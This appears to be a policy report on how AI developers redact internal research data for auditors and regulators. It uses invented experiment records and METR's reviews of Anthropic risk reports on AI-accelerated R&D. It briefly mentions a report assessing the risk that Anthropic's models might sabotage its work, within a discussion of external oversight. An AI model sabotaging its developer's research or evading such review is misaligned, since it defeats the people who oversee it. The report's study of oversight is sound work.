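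A company that gives records to a government must also consider freedom of information laws, which allow journalists and rivals to request official documents. The California Legislature exempted three kinds of document from such requests: reports of critical safety incidents, assessments of risk from internal use, and reports from employees. The Illinois General Assembly exempted the same three, along with auditors' notes and any unredacted audit report that the state holds. The exemption for unredacted reports is odd, because the law requires developers to send the state only a redacted copy. Its drafters may have expected officials to obtain the full version in some cases.

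These exemptions cover whole documents, including parts that contain no secrets, so they shield bad news as well as research methods. They might not cover a job log that a company volunteers, unless the log is part of one of the listed reports. If they don't, the company would have to rely on a more general exemption, such as the federal one for trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

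Officials may still share information that is exempt from public records requests. California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and other agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets. For assessments of internal use, the Office of Emergency Services must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know.

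Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the law to respect the confidentiality of what they receive, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risk and using their powers, and must delete it when they no longer need it. Deletion leaves fewer copies that could leak, but it could also destroy the copy an investigator needs to show that a company later changed its records. California and Illinois reduce that problem by requiring the developer to keep the originals, though a dishonest developer would then control the evidence.

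### Giving a reason for each redaction

The simplest check is to make the company state what kind of information it withheld and why. California already requires this for safety documents. The explanation has to be specific enough to be useful without revealing the secret. For example, the invented company could write that it withheld "a breakdown of the totals by project". Readers would then know that a breakdown existed and could ask an auditor whether it changed the result. If the company instead wrote "staffing for the model compression project", it would tell its rivals what C was.

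A company could also choose the categories before it knows the results. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their questions and measures in advance, as scientists do, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the findings. The same would work for redactions. If the invented company promised in quarter 1 to publish a certain measure every quarter, it could not quietly drop the measure when the number fell.

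Some guidance for developers already sorts information by who should see it. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues list the indicators that a report on internal AI use should contain. They intend the indicators on insider threats mainly for regulators, in confidence, and not for the public summary.

### Asking the auditor to vouch for the redactions

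An auditor who has seen everything can say whether the withheld parts matter. This check predates the four-company pilot. OpenAI reviewed METR's public evaluation of GPT-5 before publication, and METR staff member Lucas Sato later listed the redactions in an online comment. He said they included details of a checklist of assurances and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and that none affected METR's conclusions or tone. He considered this kind of review reasonable for a document that was not meant as robust formal oversight.

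In October 2025 Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. METR (2025) obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation, and both the report and METR's review went through several revisions. For a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed the redactions against four criteria:

- their general nature and scope
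- whether METR agreed with the reasons that Anthropic gave publicly
- whether they struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency
- whether the missing information was material.

These criteria are more demanding than the pilot's statement, which covered only materiality. If a company hid a fact for a bad reason but doing so didn't change the auditor's conclusion, the pilot's statement would not have revealed it.

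Reviewers with private access can still criticise a company in public, as METR (2026) did when it faulted Anthropic's evidence on automated research. But a company that dislikes a review might choose a different reviewer next time. Anthropic has given up some control over that choice. According to the company, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps to choose its directors, has been able to request external reviews of risk reports since April 2026 and must approve the reviewers.

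An honest statement can also leak information. The invented company's auditor would have to say that the missing breakdown changes the result, but giving the true speed-up would let a rival work out C's staffing by differencing. The auditor could instead say that the published figure greatly overstates the speed-up. A rival might still guess that staff had moved to quicker work, but would know less precisely how many.

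### Sending disputes to a referee

In METR's pilot, the company had the final say on redacting its own non-public facts. Brundage and colleagues propose sending disputes between an auditor and a company over redactions to arbitration or, once one exists, to a body that sets standards for AI audits. They also suggest that the company could publish a summary of the audit that the auditor confirms is fair, while the company's board and in some cases regulators receive the full report.

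No AI developer appears to have let an independent referee decide on its redactions. US disputes over government records offer a precedent, since a judge can read a withheld document in private and decide whether the public may see it. A referee for research records would need technical knowledge to recognise a secret in a job log. The company and the auditor would also have to agree on who appoints and pays the referee.

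The rules would need to specify whether disputed information stays secret until the referee decides. If it does, a company can delay bad news by objecting to its release, and even a two-month delay would matter for a figure that rises as fast as Anthropic's automation index. If the information comes out first, a referee who sides with the company can't make it secret again. A short deadline for the referee's decision would limit the harm from delay. Meanwhile, the auditor could publish everything that isn't in dispute and say which question the missing part affects.

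## Can protected data still show how much AI speeds up research?

An auditor with a company's full records can publish an accurate estimate of how much its research has sped up, without revealing what the research is about. It is harder to show how much of that speed-up AI caused, and outsiders will usually have to trust someone who has seen the records.

### Why the total misleads

In the invented records, completed experiments rise by 41 per cent, from 140 to 198, although every direction became only 10 per cent faster. The rest of the gain is a composition effect, a change in an average caused by a shift in the mix of work, in this case towards C's quick experiments. At quarter 1 speeds, the new staffing would have produced 180 experiments:

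198/140 = (180/140) × (198/180) ≈ 1.29 × 1.10 ≈ 1.41

The move to C accounts for the 1.29, and faster work accounts for the 1.10. A reader needs the breakdown by direction to separate the two, but that breakdown also exposes C's growth.

### A fixed-mix index

An auditor working on site can get round this with a fixed-mix index, a measure of speed that holds the mix of directions constant. A consumer price index with a fixed basket of goods works in the same way. The auditor applies each direction's quarter 2 speed to its quarter 1 staffing:

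40 × 1.1 + 30 × 1.1 + 20 × 3.3 + 10 × 1.1 = 154

The company completed 140 experiments with that staffing in quarter 1, so the index is 154/140, or 1.1. The auditor publishes only "10 per cent". The 10 per cent figure is more accurate than the raw total and reveals less, because the calculation would give 154 whether or not anyone had moved to C.

The company has to publish the index without the total, because publishing both would reveal the move to quicker work, as in the earlier differencing example.

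The index also depends on the choice of weights whenever some directions speed up more than others. Suppose C had become 50 per cent faster and the other directions had not changed. With quarter 1 staffing, the index would rise by 21 per cent (170 experiments against 140). With quarter 2 staffing, it would rise by 33 per cent (240 against 180), because C had more staff by then. If the auditor instead averaged the four speed-ups, weighting each by its direction's share of quarter 1 staff time, the gain would be 10 per cent. A company could pick whichever figure suited it, so the auditor and the company should agree on the formula before either has seen the results.

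New directions are a problem because they have no earlier speed to compare with. If the company opens a direction E in quarter 3 and gives it 20 of the 100 researcher-weeks, the auditor has to leave a fifth of the work out of the index until E has a second quarter of data. If E was only possible because of AI tools, the index doesn't measure that benefit. The auditor could warn readers that the index covers 80 per cent of staff time, but a rival would then know that a fifth of the staff had moved to something new.

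The mix of work can also change within a direction. For example, A's four extra experiments in quarter 2 might just be smaller. An auditor can check this only by reading individual entries, which is one reason to do the analysis on site. Outsiders see only the "10 per cent" figure, so they can't check this or find a mistake in the calculation.

The index also doesn't show that AI caused the gain. Fixes to the cluster's software, like those Reflection AI made during its training run, could produce the same gain.

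### What METR could conclude from a summary

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of its tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and published a summary of their answers rather than the answers themselves. It also relied on internal research tests and on monitoring for signs of acceleration, but did not publish the underlying data.

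METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, drew on information that was not public. Anthropic had given METR the survey questions, some of the monitoring results and a summary of its follow-up conversations with staff.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 49 per cent would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at zero, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1 per cent, or letting people enter any percentage.

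Five of the 16 employees first gave an answer that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. METR had no particular reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard. But following up only on worrying answers can bias a survey, because an employee who had underestimated the model would not get the same chance to reconsider.

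METR also objected to the survey's wording. The title named ASL-4, the stricter safety level that the answers would help to rule in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR rated the wording and the small sample as minor issues and the coarse answer options as a significant one.

Another objection was to how Anthropic presented the result. The risk report stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR criticised Anthropic for counting the missing response as a no. METR also wrote an updated review on the assumption that Anthropic would disclose that an answer was missing and add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed METR's review but did neither.

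Fuller access to the survey could have settled some of this. Any reader with the individual answers could have spotted the missing one, and notes of the follow-up conversations would have shown whether Anthropic pressured anyone. But even full access would not have made the employees' guesses accurate. METR had run randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity, and the results made it sceptical that people can judge this effect well. It recommended tracking other evidence, such as algorithmic efficiency over time and spending on the inputs to research.

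METR also found a gap in the argument that better survey data would not have filled. If AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while humans only chose the research direction, progress could speed up enormously without full automation. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because of its own tests and partly because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research.

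### What METR learned from the records

Later in 2026 METR got access to data much closer to what it had recommended. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, after about 11 weeks of work with the company's internal records. According to METR's summary, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the records covered algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and test scores for unreleased models. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff.

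METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence METR could publish came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

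Benchmark scores measure the models that research produces rather than the number of experiments run, so they avoid the composition effect that distorts experiment counts. They also contain little that a rival could copy. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that the index covers easily verified tasks and so could exaggerate the real improvement. METR also thought that growth in the earlier period might have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was a quarter higher than the rate in that period, an acceleration of 1.9 would fall to about 1.5.

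METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess, with a lot of uncertainty, was that the use of AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without the added use of AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so that added use made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2). Applying the same 80 per cent to METR's low and high figures gives about 1.2 and 2.1. These estimates cover only the change since the earlier period, when Anthropic's researchers were already using some AI.

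Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent estimate. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* notes that the redactions removed most of the reasoning behind the estimate. Anthropic let METR publish how much faster progress had become but not most of the evidence about why, just as "10 per cent" in the invented records is safe to publish but the breakdown behind it is not.

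Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details of what drove the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would give competitors "a roadmap". He promised that Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis.

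METR also had some doubts, even with access to the redacted evidence. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it.

### The four protections compared

The table applies each protection to the invented records.

| Protection | What it hides | From whom | Effect on the estimate of uplift | Question it can't answer |
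|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation over all directions | Each direction's staffing and output | Readers with no other figures to subtract | Shows 41% instead of 10% | Did each kind of work get faster? |
| Twelve-month delay | Recent work, until most of its secrets lose their value | Everyone outside the company | Allows the correct 10%, a year late | How fast is research now? |
| Differential privacy for whole directions | Any one direction's contribution | All readers, whatever else they know | Adds noise larger than the company's whole output, and doesn't correct for the mix | Did a small company speed up at all? |
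| On-site-only analysis with a fixed-mix index | Everything except the approved result | Everyone outside except the auditor | Gives 10%, on the auditor's word | Would someone else get the same answer from the records? |

None of the four protections shows whether AI caused the speed-up, although an auditor on site may be able to find out.

A company can combine some of these approaches, as in staged release. If the auditor reports a figure of 10 per cent and the company publishes the breakdown a year later, outsiders can redo the calculation, which gives the auditor a stronger reason to get it right. Until then, decisions may depend on a number that outsiders can't check.

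### Matching the data to the question

How much data somebody needs depends on what they want to know. A government checking whether research speed has passed a certain level, such as a doubling, may need only a yes or no. In the invented records, even the misleading total gives the right answer, because 41 per cent is far below the 100 per cent increase that a doubling requires.

Near the threshold, a crude figure can give the wrong answer. If every direction had become 60 per cent faster and the same staff had moved to C, the total would have risen from 140 to 288, and the company would appear to have more than doubled its speed when it had not. The auditor would need the breakdown to answer correctly, but could still publish a one-word answer.

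A single word can also leave out too much, as a dispute over Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. The public report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put its central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the company had already exceeded that factor. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

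In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also wrote that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. "Not yet by a factor of 2" would have been true whether the acceleration was by a factor of 1.2 or 1.97. An estimate with a range would have told readers much more about the acceleration, while probably revealing little more about Anthropic's methods.

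Measuring a trend requires definitions that stay the same. If a company overcounts experiments in the same way every quarter, its totals will be wrong, but the change between quarters can still be right. Two estimates for Anthropic lack this consistency. The technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7, and METR's figure a short time later was 1.9. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, so the difference does not by itself show a further speed-up. Comparing the two dates would require calculating both figures with the same set of models.

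Surveys can also show a trend if the wording stays the same. METR (2026) asked technical staff to compare the value of their work with and without AI tools. Respondents estimated that the tools multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. If people exaggerate by the same factor every year, the proportional rise from 1.3 to 2 is still accurate. But respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory, so repeating the survey each year would be more reliable.

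Estimates of AI speedup depend on what is measured. In the same survey, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, while the median increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. At Anthropic, staff estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. For example, if a project spends half its time on staff work and half waiting for experiments to run, a 12-fold speedup in staff work reduces the total time to 0.5/12 + 0.5, or about 0.54, of the original. The whole project is then only about 1.8 times as fast.

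To find out what caused a speed-up, someone has to see detailed records. Suppose the invented company's auditor finds that only A and C used AI agents in quarter 2. B and D also became 10 per cent faster, so something else probably caused the gain, such as a faster cluster. If all four directions had used agents, the auditor couldn't make this comparison and would have to look at how much each team used them and whether compute per researcher also rose. Chan and colleagues stress that no single metric tracks automation perfectly, but that several together can offset one another's weaknesses.

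A randomised trial would give a clearer answer. The company could randomly choose which experiments staff may use AI for, then compare how long the two groups of experiments take. With enough experiments, the groups would be similar on average in everything else, including their mix of research directions. The company could then publish the difference in time as a single percentage, without naming any direction. Chan and colleagues include trials comparing humans and AI among their metrics, but warn that these trials take significantly more effort than surveys or standard tests. A company racing its rivals may also be unwilling to ban AI from half of its experiments.

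More than one outsider could see the detailed records. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should obtain METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary. A second reader with technical staff could check whether the evidence supports the 80 per cent figure without making that evidence public.

Forecasting AI progress takes more than an estimate of AI's current effect on research speed. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. Toner and colleagues found that experts who expect rapid automation and those who expect a plateau start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not settle their disagreement. Both groups could accept that AI has doubled the speed of research and still disagree about what happens next.
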